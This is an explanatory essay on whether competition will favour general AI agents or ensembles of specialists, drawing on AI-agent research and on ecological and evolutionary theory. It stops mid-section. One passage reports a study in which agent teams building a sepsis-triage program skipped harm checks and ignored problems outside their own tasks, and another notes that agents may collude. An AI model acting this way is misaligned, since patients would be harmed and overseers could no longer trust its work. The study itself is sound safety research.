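# Will competition favour general AI agents or ensembles of specialist systems?

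## What are general agents and ensembles of specialists?

A general AI agent is a single system that takes on a wide range of tasks and acts without a person approving each step. An ensemble of specialists covers a similar range with several systems that each do a narrow job. Usually another system, the orchestrator, divides up the work and assigns it. Companies and armed forces keep the AI that serves them and drop the rest, and over enough time their choices should favour one arrangement or some mixture of the two. Ecologists have long studied a similar question about when an animal species that can live almost anywhere displaces one that lives in a single habitat, and when it loses out.

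Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed uses of the word "agent" in *Defining AI Agents* and found that it has no standard definition. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which requires that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) direct its own steps and choose its own software. Neither definition specifies how many kinds of task the system can handle, or whether it is one system or several, so a language-model program that only rebooks cancelled flights could meet both.

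### Breadth, autonomy and unity

Breadth, autonomy and unity are distinct properties. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do adequately. Autonomy is the extent to which it acts without human approval. Unity is whether one system does the work or several share it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade breadth (they call it generality) and autonomy on separate scales from 0 to 5. A program that has mastered one game gets a 1 for generality, and a system able to do every human cognitive task would get a 5. They adapt the autonomy scale from the one that engineers use for self-driving cars. They then score four systems. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. A Waymo driverless taxi gets 4 and 2. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets 2 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language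 model with access to a browser and other software, gets 3 and 3. So the most autonomous system of the four is narrower than the least autonomous one. The scores are the authors' own judgements and the systems are old by now, but it takes only one such pair to show that breadth and autonomy can come apart. The "Levels of AGI" scheme from Google DeepMind also keeps them apart, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do.)

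Autonomy is also easier to change than breadth. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and illustrates this with an imaginary agent whose model, software and computer stay the same throughout. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user plans the work and does the searching, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked. At the second level, the two agree on a plan and divide the tasks. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the research itself, but consults the user about which literature to explore. At the next level the user only approves, and at the highest the user only watches. The agent is equally competent at every level. A buyer can therefore choose a broad system and give it little autonomy, so strong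 sales of broad systems are not in themselves evidence of demand for autonomy.

At the low end of the autonomy scale stand tools: AI systems that inform or produce something on request and leave each action to a person. Whether tools can hold their own against agents is an old dispute in AI safety. (Engineers also use "tools" for the browsers, calculators and other programs that an agent can run; "software tools" will do for those.)

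Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's other two scales measure a system's effect on its surroundings and the complexity of its goals. None of their scales measures unity, which is the main subject of *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). In that paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (2019) was a forerunner of this idea. Their example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find the trends. Agent A then combines the results in a summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. An ensemble can therefore be as broad as a general agent, and it can be as autonomous if nobody checks the hand-offs.

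The number of systems in a product depends partly on who is counting. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, a product that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other parts. Customers see ChatGPT as one system. To compare general agents with specialists, it helps to look at where the work divides. If a job passes from one agent to another, something has to split it, hand it over and join the results. The added time and errors are the ensemble's coordination overhead, which an agent that does the whole job itself doesn't have. A product that only sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model is a borderline case, since it chooses between models without dividing the job.

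The main combinations look like this in everyday use:

| Kind of system | Breadth | Autonomy | Unity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Broad | Low | One | A chatbot drafts a letter of complaint; the user edits and sends it |
| General agent | Broad | High | One | An assistant compares holidays, books one and files the receipts |
| Narrow autonomous system | Narrow | High | One | A driverless taxi |
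| Narrow tool | Narrow | Low | One | A program marks a suspicious patch on a scan for a doctor to judge |
| Ensemble under a general orchestrator | Broad | Low or high | Several | A general model hands parts of a programming job to cheaper models |

An individual can build the last arrangement. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) describes a personal set-up in which Anthropic's Fable model orchestrates the work and smaller models carry it out.

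### Specialists by training and specialists by instruction

Most of these systems now start from a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. GPT-3, an early example, had 175 billion parameters. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and most expensive stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

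Developers can then train the model further on narrower data, such as a large collection of radiological images. This produces a specialised model whose parameters differ from those of the general model. Other specialised models don't start from a general model. AlphaGo, for example, learned only from games of Go.

A role-specialised agent is a different thing that often goes by the same name. *Symphony-Coord* (2026), for example, used one model, DeepSeek-V3, with five system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before any request). One prompt told the model that it was a code implementation specialist. The software that distributed the work treated the five versions as separate candidate agents, though their parameters were identical. *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA* (2026) notes that some designers of multi-agent systems give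 each agent its own model, while others write several roles for a shared one.

Specialist training and assigned roles must be kept separate because they bear on different questions. Extra training on scans may make a model better at scans and worse at other things, and a developer who then wants a legal specialist has to train again. Assigning a role takes only a paragraph of text and leaves the model's other abilities unchanged, but it may not add much. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports a test that changed only the role, keeping the model (the small GPT-4o-mini), data and task fixed. Professional labels gave no gain over having no role. Tying the role to a software tool that profiles the dataset changed the scores on some datasets, but not always for the better. On one, the score fell to 18.7, from the thirties without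 a role. The test covered one small model and a handful of datasets, but it suggests that what an agent can see and use matters more than the role it is given.

When a team of role-specialised agents outperforms a single agent running on the same model, the improvement therefore comes from the division of labour. It is not evidence that narrow models are better, because every agent in the team runs on a general model.

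### Niches, trade-offs and selection

In ecology, a species' niche is the range of conditions and resources it can live on. The monarch butterfly's niche is narrow in at least one respect, because it lays its eggs only on milkweed. A generalist has a broad niche. Raccoons, for example, live across most of North and Central America and eat berries, insects, eggs and small animals. A specialist does well in few conditions, like the koala, which lives on eucalyptus leaves. Most species fall somewhere between the two. The same terms can describe firms and AI systems, using markets or tasks instead of habitats and food.

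The usual reason to think breadth puts generalists at a disadvantage to specialists is a trade-off: what improves performance in one condition harms it in another. A seal's flippers make it fast in the water and clumsy on land. The trade-off is weak if a generalist's average performance across the conditions is higher than a specialist's, and strong if it is lower. Much of the ecological theory depends on that difference. Generalists can also lose time, energy or output when they change from one condition or task to another, which is called a switching cost. A bumblebee that has learned to get nectar from one kind of flower is slow at first when it moves to a kind with a different shape.

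By these definitions, a role-specialised agent is a generalist with a narrow role, and it could switch to other work immediately.

Selection is the process by which some variants last and multiply more than others. It needs variation, retention of some variants while others are dropped, and copying, which makes the retained variants more common. Nobody has to intend the outcome. AI meets all three conditions, and copying is unusually easy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that software duplicates so readily that developers can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of instances.

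In a market, buyers, developers and investors do most of the selecting. Buyers renew or cancel subscriptions, developers decide which models to train further, and investors decide which developers to fund. Tomašev and colleagues expect buyers to favour variety because a leading model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses often settle for a cheaper one that is good enough. This argument depends on prices, which change. In a war, procurement officials and commanders choose systems first, then the enemy destroys those that do not work. Other armies watch and copy what works. Between wars, systems don't face this test from an enemy, so a force may keep a poor design for years without finding out.

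Buyers and officials can also favour or reject each of the three properties separately. An army might want a single broad model for all its staff offices but require an officer to approve each order. It would then be choosing breadth and unity but not autonomy.

### What general agents can do in late 2026

General agents are now serious competitors for long pieces of work, at least where someone can check the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in the time a human takes. It updated its measurements in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). In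 December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues could still put most models below three hours on software tasks. Models do less well at work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research institute Epoch AI tried models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors to those two, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Mollick (2026), in *Fable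 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, if that means matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but adds that it remains well behind people in parts of many tasks.

### Why the answer matters for safety

A general agent puts capability and discretion in one system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect a narrow agent's failures to stay mostly within its field, whereas a general agent may carry a fault from one field into others or be used in ways nobody anticipated. More autonomy also means less frequent or weaker oversight. But a developer with a single agent has only one system to test and correct, and Tomašev and colleagues observe that most existing safety methods assume a single agent.

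An ensemble spreads capability and discretion across its agents, but it brings its own risks. Hammond and colleagues sort these into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where agents that should compete, such as rival sellers, cooperate instead. Responsibility is also harder to trace when many agents contributed to the result. Tomašev and colleagues add that a patchwork of agents could become generally capable without a clear moment when an evaluator would notice.

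Some experimental evidence suggests that dividing work among agents can itself make AI less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all on the same model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for the program to catch at least 95% of cases but set a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to decide which goal to prioritise. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gap was about five points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished program for harm and more likely to pass over a problem outside their own assignment.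 Letting them review each other's work did not reliably help. Making one coder responsible for overall safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements first brought the teams back to the single agent's level. These role-specialised agents had identical parameters, so the loss of safety came from how the team divided the work. The size of the loss was hard to predict, as Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models on another task.

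## When does ecological theory favour generalists?

Weather, food and enemies vary almost everywhere, and a species that copes with more of that variation can live in more places. In the 1960s the ecologist Richard Levins asked why, then, every species isn't a generalist. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) traces much of the later theory to his question. Since specialists persist, being a generalist must have disadvantages, and Levins worked out when they outweigh the benefits. His answer depends on how much conditions differ and whether one individual experiences them all or they change only from one generation to the next.

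Biologists of the time mostly saw fitness (success at surviving and reproducing) as the match between an organism and a fixed environment. According to *A strategy to what end?* (Hasnes-Beninson, 2024), a history of Levins's research programme, Levins dropped the assumption that the environment was fixed. A trait that suits this year's conditions perfectly may be fatal in next year's, so he treated selection as acting on an organism's whole way of coping with change.

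### The fitness set

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, plots each type that a species could produce as a point on a graph, with its fitness in condition A on one axis and its fitness in condition B on the other. Together, these points make up the fitness set.

If one specialist scores 1.0 in condition A and 0.2 in condition B, and another scores the reverse, each averages 0.6 over equal amounts of A and B. The trade-off is weak if a generalist can score 0.7 in both conditions, because it then beats the specialists' average. The trade-off is strong if the best available generalist scores only 0.5 in both. On the graph, the 0.7 generalist lies outside the straight line that joins the two specialists, and the 0.5 generalist lies inside it.

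Levins argued that the shape of the trade-off depends on how far apart the two conditions are, compared with what one individual can tolerate. Each type has a best condition and does worse as conditions move away from it. If performance falls off along a bell curve, and each specialist scores 1 in its own condition and 0.2 in the other, a type halfway between them scores about 0.67 in both. This is above the specialists' average of 0.6, so the trade-off is weak. If the conditions are further apart, so that each specialist scores only 0.05 in the other condition, the halfway type scores 0.47. This is below the specialists' average of 0.525, so the trade-off is strong, although the curve has kept its shape.

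Generalists tend to do well when the same traits are useful in different environments. A bird with a medium bill, for example, can feed well enough on two kinds of prey if they are alike, but does badly if one requires a long bill and the other a short one. Wang and Dai (2019), in *Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes*, found the same pattern in a simulation. They scored the fitness of every genotype in two environments, where each genotype had 12 sites with two possible states. Some sites had the same effect on fitness in both environments, while at the rest a gain in one was a loss in the other. Generalists, meaning genotypes that no single change could improve in either environment, were fitter on average than specialists once about seven to nine of the 12 sites had the same effect in both environments, with fewer needed when the sites interacted more strongly.

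### When one life includes both conditions

If A never changes, the A-specialist scores 1.0 and both generalists lose. Variation can let a generalist win, depending on its grain. An environment is fine-grained if one individual meets all the conditions during its life, and coarse-grained if it meets only one. The same mixed wood is fine-grained for a jay that visits hundreds of trees and coarse-grained for a caterpillar that never leaves its oak.

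In a fine-grained environment good and bad spells average out within each life. If a share p of life passes in A, Levins's formula for overall fitness W is

W = p × W_A + (1 − p) × W_B

where W_A and W_B are the type's scores in the two conditions. With equal shares, the 0.7 generalist beats the specialists' 0.6 and the 0.5 generalist loses to it. Unequal shares help one of the specialists. The A-specialist averages 0.2 + 0.8p, which passes 0.7 once A takes up more than 62.5% of life. So even with a weak trade-off, the generalist wins only if neither condition is much commoner than the other. The 0.5 generalist can't win at any mixture, because one of the two specialists always averages at least 0.6.

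Visher and Boots report a similar rule from models of parasites with two kinds of host: specialists evolve when a generalist is less than half as fit on each host as that host's specialist. The threshold is one half when specialists score zero outside their specialty, because they then average 0.5. In the A/B example, specialists score 0.2 outside their specialty, which raises the threshold to 0.6.

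Scott, Kiers and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary maintenance of genomic diversity within arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi*, applied Levins's formula to soil fungi that trade minerals for carbon with plant roots. One fungal network can grow on several plants at once and may contain genetically different nuclei. The model has two kinds of nuclei, each suited to one plant species. As the share of suitable nuclei, x, increases, the network's fitness on a plant rises from a floor to 1.0 along the curve x^α. If the floor is 0.2 and the two kinds of nuclei and the two plant species are equally common, the network's fitness is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^α. This equals 0.7 when α is about 0.68, 0.6 when α is 1, and 0.5 when α is about 1.4.

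A weak trade-off therefore means diminishing returns to specialisation (α below 1), and a strong one means accelerating returns. (Scott and colleagues call the curve for diminishing returns concave, while Levins calls the matching fitness set convex.) Returns might diminish in a large network with few plant partners, because it has more nuclei than it can use, so extra specialised ones add little. They might accelerate if plants cut off poor partners, since a small share of suitable nuclei would then bring the network almost nothing. The best generalist may also be an uneven mixture. If α is 0.5 and three quarters of the network's contacts are with one plant species, the best network has 90% of its nuclei suited to that species.

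Whether generalists win also depends on how performance translates into offspring. Frankel, Pontius and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis*, simulated *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards food and found that different distances from the food called for different ways of swimming. They point out that if selection rewards top performers disproportionately, a weak trade-off in performance can become a strong one in fitness. Suppose offspring rise with the square of the score. The specialist's 1.0 and 0.2 become 1.0 and 0.04, which average 0.52, while the 0.7 generalist's score becomes 0.49, so the generalist now loses. Selection favours generalists instead if there is a pass mark and scoring above it brings no further benefit. With a pass mark of 0.5, even the weaker generalist passes in both conditions, while each specialist passes in only one.

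### When conditions change between generations

If the whole population instead alternates between A and B each generation, a lineage's growth over time is the product of its scores, because each generation starts from the survivors of the last. The right average is therefore the geometric mean, which for two generations is the square root of the product of the two scores. The specialist's is √(1.0 × 0.2), or about 0.45, so even the 0.5 generalist outgrows it.

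The gap widens quickly. The table below assumes that a score of 1.0 means two surviving offspring per parent and that each lineage starts with 1,000 individuals.

| Lineage | Average growth per generation | Size after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of specialist | × 0.89 | 328 |
| Generalist scoring 0.5 | × 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Half A-specialists, half B-specialists in every generation | × 1.2 | 6,192 |
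| Generalist scoring 0.7 | × 1.4 | 28,925 |

Bad generations weigh heavily because later success cannot fully make up for the losses. A score of zero in a single generation ends the lineage, however well it did before. Which strategy does better still depends on how common each condition is. The A-specialist overtakes the 0.5 generalist once A occurs in more than about 57% of generations, and the 0.7 generalist once A occurs in more than about 78%. Within a single life the second threshold was only 62.5%, so uncertainty between generations keeps the generalist ahead over a considerably wider range of frequencies.

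Growth multiplies in this way only if the whole lineage faces the same condition at the same time. If half the offspring land in A and half in B each generation, births in one make up for deaths in the other, so the scores add again.

The third row of the table shows bet-hedging, in which a lineage gives up some success in good times to avoid disaster in bad ones. Whatever the condition, half the offspring score 1.0 and half score 0.2, so the lineage averages 0.6 every time. That beats the 0.5 generalist, though not the 0.7 one. Desert annuals do something similar when only some of their seeds sprout after rain and the rest stay dormant in case of drought. When the trade-off is strong, a lineage can therefore cope best with change between generations by producing a mix of different specialists. In simulations, Frankel and colleagues showed that even genetically identical bacteria could gain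 a useful spread of behaviour from random differences in protein levels.

An even split is best when the conditions are equally common. If A occurs in seven generations out of ten, the best lineage in the example makes 80% of its offspring A-specialists. Once A occurs in at least five generations out of six, hedging no longer helps, and the best lineage makes only A-specialists.

Levins checked his result with a different model, in which a species divides a fixed total of performance among many conditions, and performance devoted to one does not help in another. If the conditions average out within an individual's lifetime, the species does best by devoting the whole total to the most common one. If they vary over time, it does best by giving each condition a share equal to its frequency. A third model, with one gene in two versions, gave a similar result. All three models are unrealistic,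 but in different ways, and Levins trusted what they had in common, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In all three, uncertainty broadens niches, while conditions that are very different but reliably mixed favour specialisation.

### Types that switch

So far every individual has kept the same abilities for life. A flexible type can change with the conditions, as an animal does when it grows a winter coat. Suppose it scores 1.0 in both A and B but loses a share c of one period's output at each change, and the conditions change every n periods. Its average output is

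1 − c/n

which beats the 0.7 generalist when c/n is below 0.3. If each change costs a whole period (c = 1), the conditions have to hold for at least four periods. If they change every period, the type can afford to lose less than 30% of its output each time. Sense organs and spare equipment may also need upkeep. If that takes a tenth of all output, c/n has to be below 0.2.

This calculation applies to output, such as food gathered, which adds up over time. Offspring multiply from one generation to the next, so a poor start after each change reduces long-term growth more than a simple average would suggest. For example, a lineage that adapts one generation late might score 0.2 in the first generation after each change and 1.0 in the others. It would beat a generalist that always scores 0.7 if conditions lasted at least three generations by simple averaging, but at least five by the geometric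 mean, which accounts for multiplication.

Levins worried about such delays, especially in species that adapt only through genetic change from one generation to the next. According to Hasnes-Beninson, he warned in a 1968 book that conditions may have changed again by the time an adaptation arrives. In the worst case, A and B alternate every generation and the lineage always adapts to the previous generation's conditions. It then scores 0.2 every time and does worse than a specialist that never changes.

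The benefit of flexibility also depends on accurate information. Even a type that can switch instantly and without penalty scores only 0.2 when it misreads the conditions and takes the wrong form, so it beats the 0.7 generalist only if it is wrong less than 37.5% of the time. Some organisms switch at random, without using information about the conditions. According to earlier theory summarised by Wang and Dai, random switching between specialist forms does best when the environment changes slowly, and a single generalist form does best when it changes fast, for example more than once in the life of a cell.

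### Costs of breadth without a trade-off

Biologists do not always find trade-offs when they look for them, which is one reason to ask whether breadth could be a disadvantage even without a trade-off. Suppose a perfect generalist scores 1.0 in both condition A and condition B, separate genes control the two abilities, and each individual lives in only one condition. A harmful mutation in a gene for B does no damage to an individual living in A, so selection can remove it only through individuals living in B.

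Tadeusz Kawecki set out this argument in *Accumulation of deleterious mutations and the evolutionary cost of being a generalist* (1994). A specialist's genes face selection in every individual, but in each generation some of a generalist's genes escape selection and accumulate harmful mutations. Kawecki, Barton and Fry (1997), in *Mutational collapse of fitness in marginal habitats*, then modelled a habitat that contributes little to a population's reproduction. If that contribution is below a threshold, selection there is too weak to keep up with harmful mutations. Fitness in the habitat falls, so it contributes even less and selection weakens further, until the population is a specialist on its main habitat. Someone who measured the population's fitness afterwards might find 1.0 in the main habitat and 0.2 in the marginal one, and wrongly infer a trade-off between them.

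Generalists are also less likely to keep a mutation that helps in only one environment, as Michael Whitlock argued in 1996. If a mutation raises fitness by 1% in environment A and does nothing in B, a population that reproduces equally in both gains only 0.5% from it. New mutations often die out by chance, and the probability that a helpful one survives is roughly twice its average benefit, or about 2% for an A-specialist and 1% for the generalist.

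Visher and Boots note, however, that a generalist that lives in twice as many places may have twice the population, and so twice as many mutations. The extra mutations then make up for each one's lower chance of establishing itself, so helpful mutations become established as often as in the specialist. Each one still takes longer to spread, so the generalist may fall behind if conditions keep changing.

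Bono, Draghi and Turner (2020), in *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion*, build on this point about speed. They suggest that a generalist could match every specialist today and still lose later because it improves more slowly. Selection on it is weaker, and it has fewer useful mutations available, because a change that helps in one condition has to be at least tolerable in the others. The disadvantage should be greatest against an opponent that evolves in response. A parasite with several hosts, for example, has to keep up with all of their defences at once instead of just one host's. Bono and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested the hypothesis directly.

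If slower improvement were the only problem, a generalist in a stable world would eventually catch up. *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* (Draghi, 2021) uses simulations to show why it may never do so. Each population had 10,000 individuals, which encountered condition A 75% of the time and condition B 25% of the time. One hundred genes controlled performance only in A, and another hundred only in B. Performance started at about half the maximum in both conditions. Individuals could evolve to refuse B and search again, at a 25% risk of dying each time. The best possible type was a generalist that performed perfectly in both conditions and never had to search again.

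Many populations never became generalists. All 400 populations became specialists on A when individuals inherited all their genes as one block, and 204 out of 400 did when the genes mixed freely. Performance in A improved faster because A was more common, and once it was about 1.44 times performance in B, refusing B was worth the risk. Individuals then seldom lived in B, so their ability there stopped improving or decayed. In a wider set of runs, no population that had specialised by the halfway point lost its specialisation in the remaining 200,000 generations. This effect requires B to be clearly rarer than A, and Draghi found that crowding in A made it less likely.

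### How generalists and specialists coexist

So far, the A/B scores haven't depended on how many rivals a type has. In nature, a successful type depletes its own food, which changes which other types can survive alongside it. Suppose A and B are neighbouring habitats and each specialist stays in its own. The A-specialist multiplies until food in A is so scarce that a type scoring 1.0 only just replaces itself, and the B-specialist does the same in B. A generalist scoring 0.7 can't replace itself in either habitat, so it dies out despite its weak trade-off.

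The generalist won earlier because the specialists had to spend half their lives in the wrong condition. Specialists avoid that penalty if they can choose where to live, or if something else puts them in the right place, as when a group assigns tasks among its members. But searching takes time, and a specialist beats the 0.7 generalist only if it spends less than 30% of its time searching. Generalists therefore do better where good patches are small and far apart.

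If there is no B-specialist, food in B is plentiful because nothing eats it efficiently, and the 0.7 generalist can live on it even though it would lose to the specialist in A. Ecologists call such an unused opportunity an empty niche. The generalist succeeds there only until a B-specialist arrives or evolves. The specialist can sustain its population on less food than the generalist needs, so it eats the supply down below that level and the generalist declines. Visher and Boots therefore expect the advantage of an empty niche to be temporary. How long it lasts depends on how quickly specialists appear, which can't be predicted from theory alone.

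Generalists persist only if something keeps creating openings or keeps specialists from using them fully. Storms or disease might clear specialists out of some patches, and a generalist that spreads quickly could live off those patches until the specialists return. A change of season might also help it by weakening the local specialist for a time. Frequent movement between habitats can favour generalists too. Visher and Boots describe models in which parasites pass more often between two kinds of host than within each kind. A parasite that can infect both then has an advantage, even if this breadth makes it do less well in each.

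Coevolution can also maintain a range of niche breadths, as in another model that Visher and Boots review. Some parasites infect many host strains and others few, and hosts differ in how many parasites they resist. For both, greater breadth has a disadvantage, which for hosts is slower reproduction. A host whose resistance exactly matches its parasite's range benefits from a change in either direction. A little more resistance lets it escape infection, while less lets it reproduce faster, and it would have been infected anyway. The hosts therefore split into more and less resistant strains, the parasites divide those strains among themselves, and broad and narrow types of both persist together.

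Generalists may help to keep specialists alive. *Coexistence mechanism of ecological specialists and generalists* (Duan, Hang and colleagues, 2024) simulated communities based on 12 real plant-pollinator networks, with assumed competition among the plants and among the pollinators. Removing generalists, defined as species with many partners, could make a local community collapse, while removing specialists, defined as those with few, rarely did. As competition increased, generalists declined gradually, but specialists dropped suddenly from high to low numbers. Because the definitions are based on partners, the collapse shows how much a community can depend on its best-connected members, regardless of how well they perform in any one condition.

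## Do generalists pay for their breadth in evolution experiments?

In Levins's theory the outcome depends on how a generalist's scores compare with specialists' scores, and evolution experiments can measure this directly. Researchers split one stock of a fast-breeding organism into many populations. Some live in constant conditions, others in a mixture of conditions or in conditions that alternate. After tens or thousands of generations, they test every population in every condition. By then the populations from constant conditions should be specialists and the rest generalists. Several populations get each treatment, which helps separate its effect from luck.

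Breadth can put a generalist at a disadvantage in two ways. It may score lower than each specialist does at home, in the condition where that specialist evolved. It may also score lower than a specialist's average across all the conditions, which makes the trade-off strong. The 0.7 generalist in the earlier example scored lower than both specialists did at home but higher than their average across conditions, so evidence of the first disadvantage is not evidence of the second.

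### Parasites and crop mites

Legros and Koella (2010), in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, looked for both costs in a single-celled parasite of mosquito larvae. They used four lines of the yellow fever mosquito, each descended from one female. They raised some parasite populations on only one line, some on an equal mixture of all four, and some on a different line each generation. After 13 generations, the single-line specialists infected 73.7% of larvae from their own line but 53.5% from the other lines. Parasites from the mixture infected 63.4%, and those from the alternating sequence 63.6%.

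The generalists were therefore about ten percentage points behind the specialists on the specialists' home lines. Across all four lines, the generalists averaged 63.5% and the specialists 58.5%, which would make the trade-off weak. But that difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.083). If the two groups were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve. The paper's abstract nevertheless cites the difference as support for a cost of specialisation.

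Legros and Koella acknowledge that the generalists might have caught up in a longer experiment, even on the specialists' own lines, where the gap was clearer. A parasite that alternated among four lines spent only three or four of its 13 generations on each, so it had less time to adapt to any of them. They also couldn't store the original parasite for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the specialists had become better on their own line, worse on the others, or both.

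In *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?*, Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022) ran a longer experiment on the wheat curl mite, a crop pest. They kept ten populations on wheat and ten on barley, and moved another ten between the two every three generations. They then counted how many mites each kind of population produced in two weeks on four plants. The table is calculated from the populations' growth rates, and a figure above 1 means the alternating populations produced more mites than the specialists.

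| Test plant | Generation | Compared with wheat specialists | Compared with barley specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 60 | 0.6 | no clear difference |
| Barley | 60 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Rye | 60 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Smooth brome | 45 | 24 | 2.4 |

By generation 45, the generalists were well behind the wheat specialists on wheat, but they had kept level with the barley specialists on barley. They were behind on barley only at generation 60.

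By generation 60, the barley specialists matched the generalists on wheat and beat them on barley, so the generalists' breadth gave them no advantage over the barley specialists on either crop. The barley specialists probably did well on wheat because the original mites came from wheat fields. Their populations started out able to live on wheat and did not lose that ability in 60 generations. The generalists did beat both kinds of specialist on rye and brome, which no population had met during the experiment. Skoracka and colleagues don't know why. The generalists may have evolved an all-purpose way of coping with plant defences, or they may have kept more genetic variation.

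### What it costs yeast to switch

None of these results isolates the growth lost when an organism switches between foods. *Different Levels of Catabolite Repression Optimize Growth in Stable and Variable Environments* (New, Cerulus and colleagues, 2014) measured this loss in brewer's yeast. Glucose shuts off the genes that yeast needs for other foods. When the glucose runs out, the cells have to turn those genes on, and growth slows or stops until they do.

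The team grew 18 strains on plentiful glucose, and again on a small amount, so that the cells had to switch to living on the alcohol they had made. Average growth was 10% lower with the switch in some strains and 70% lower in others. These figures cover a period with only one switch, so the losses would be smaller if the cells spent longer on each food. Part of the loss may also come from alcohol being a poorer food. But the delay in switching foods matters too, because the strains that lost most tended to be those whose cells took longest to start dividing after an abrupt move from glucose to maltose, another sugar. In one strain, fewer than one cell in 150 resumed growth during the recording.

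New and colleagues then tested whether selection could shorten the delay. They took a laboratory strain that switches slowly and moved 12 populations back and forth, with about ten generations on glucose and five on maltose in each cycle. After about 90 generations, 11 of the 12 switched faster. In a repeat with 12 new populations, all 12 switched faster after about 120 generations. Nearly all of these populations had mutations in the same gene, *HXK2*, which helps the cell sense glucose. The mutations weakened the shut-off, so many of these cells kept some of their maltose genes running while they still had glucose. Cells with the mutations needed about 4.6 hours to start growing on maltose, compared with 12.7 hours for evolved cells without them. They also switched better to alcohol and to galactose, although the experiment had selected only for switching to maltose.

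The generalists' faster switching came with slower growth on steady glucose. The same alternating conditions also produced specialists in a few populations. These cells grew faster on glucose than the original strain but had a longer delay when switching.

The team grew a specialist and a fast switcher together in the same culture. The specialist grew about 28% faster than the fast switcher on steady glucose. When each day had 4 hours on maltose and 20 on glucose, the specialist took over. With 8 hours on maltose and 16 on glucose, the two stayed at roughly equal numbers. With 12 hours on each, the fast switcher won, even though it grew about 40% more slowly than the specialist during the glucose hours.

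Every schedule had the same number of switches per day, so the outcome depended on how long each spell lasted. In a short maltose spell, the slow switcher can do well by waiting. In a separate test, New and colleagues returned cells to glucose when half of them had committed to maltose. The cells that had not yet committed grew faster than the others for at least two divisions. Switching back also slows growth, and a cell that never switched avoids that delay.

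Yeast has evolved a similar solution in other experiments. In *High-Resolution Mutation Mapping Reveals Parallel Experimental Evolution in Yeast*, Segrè, Murray and Leu (2006) examined four strains that had adapted independently to fluctuating glucose and galactose. All four had mutations in *GAL80*, the gene that keeps the galactose genes switched off.

It is less clear that fast switching has to slow growth. Among the 18 original strains, New and colleagues did not find the same conflict between quick switching and fast growth on glucose. They suggest that further mutations may make up for the damage done by the first. If so, the slower growth is a side effect of mutations that evolved in about 100 generations, and yeast with a longer history of changing food may largely avoid it.

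### Costs that are missing or late

Some generalists seem to lose nothing by their breadth. Visher and Boots describe viruses that alternated between human and dog cells and became fitter in both. Finding out how common such cases are requires many populations. In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed 448 yeast lineages for about 500 generations, half in salt experiments and half in copper experiments. Some lineages received a constant dose of zero, 40% or 80% of the amount that would have killed the original yeast. For the others, the dose changed every day, for example between zero and 80%.

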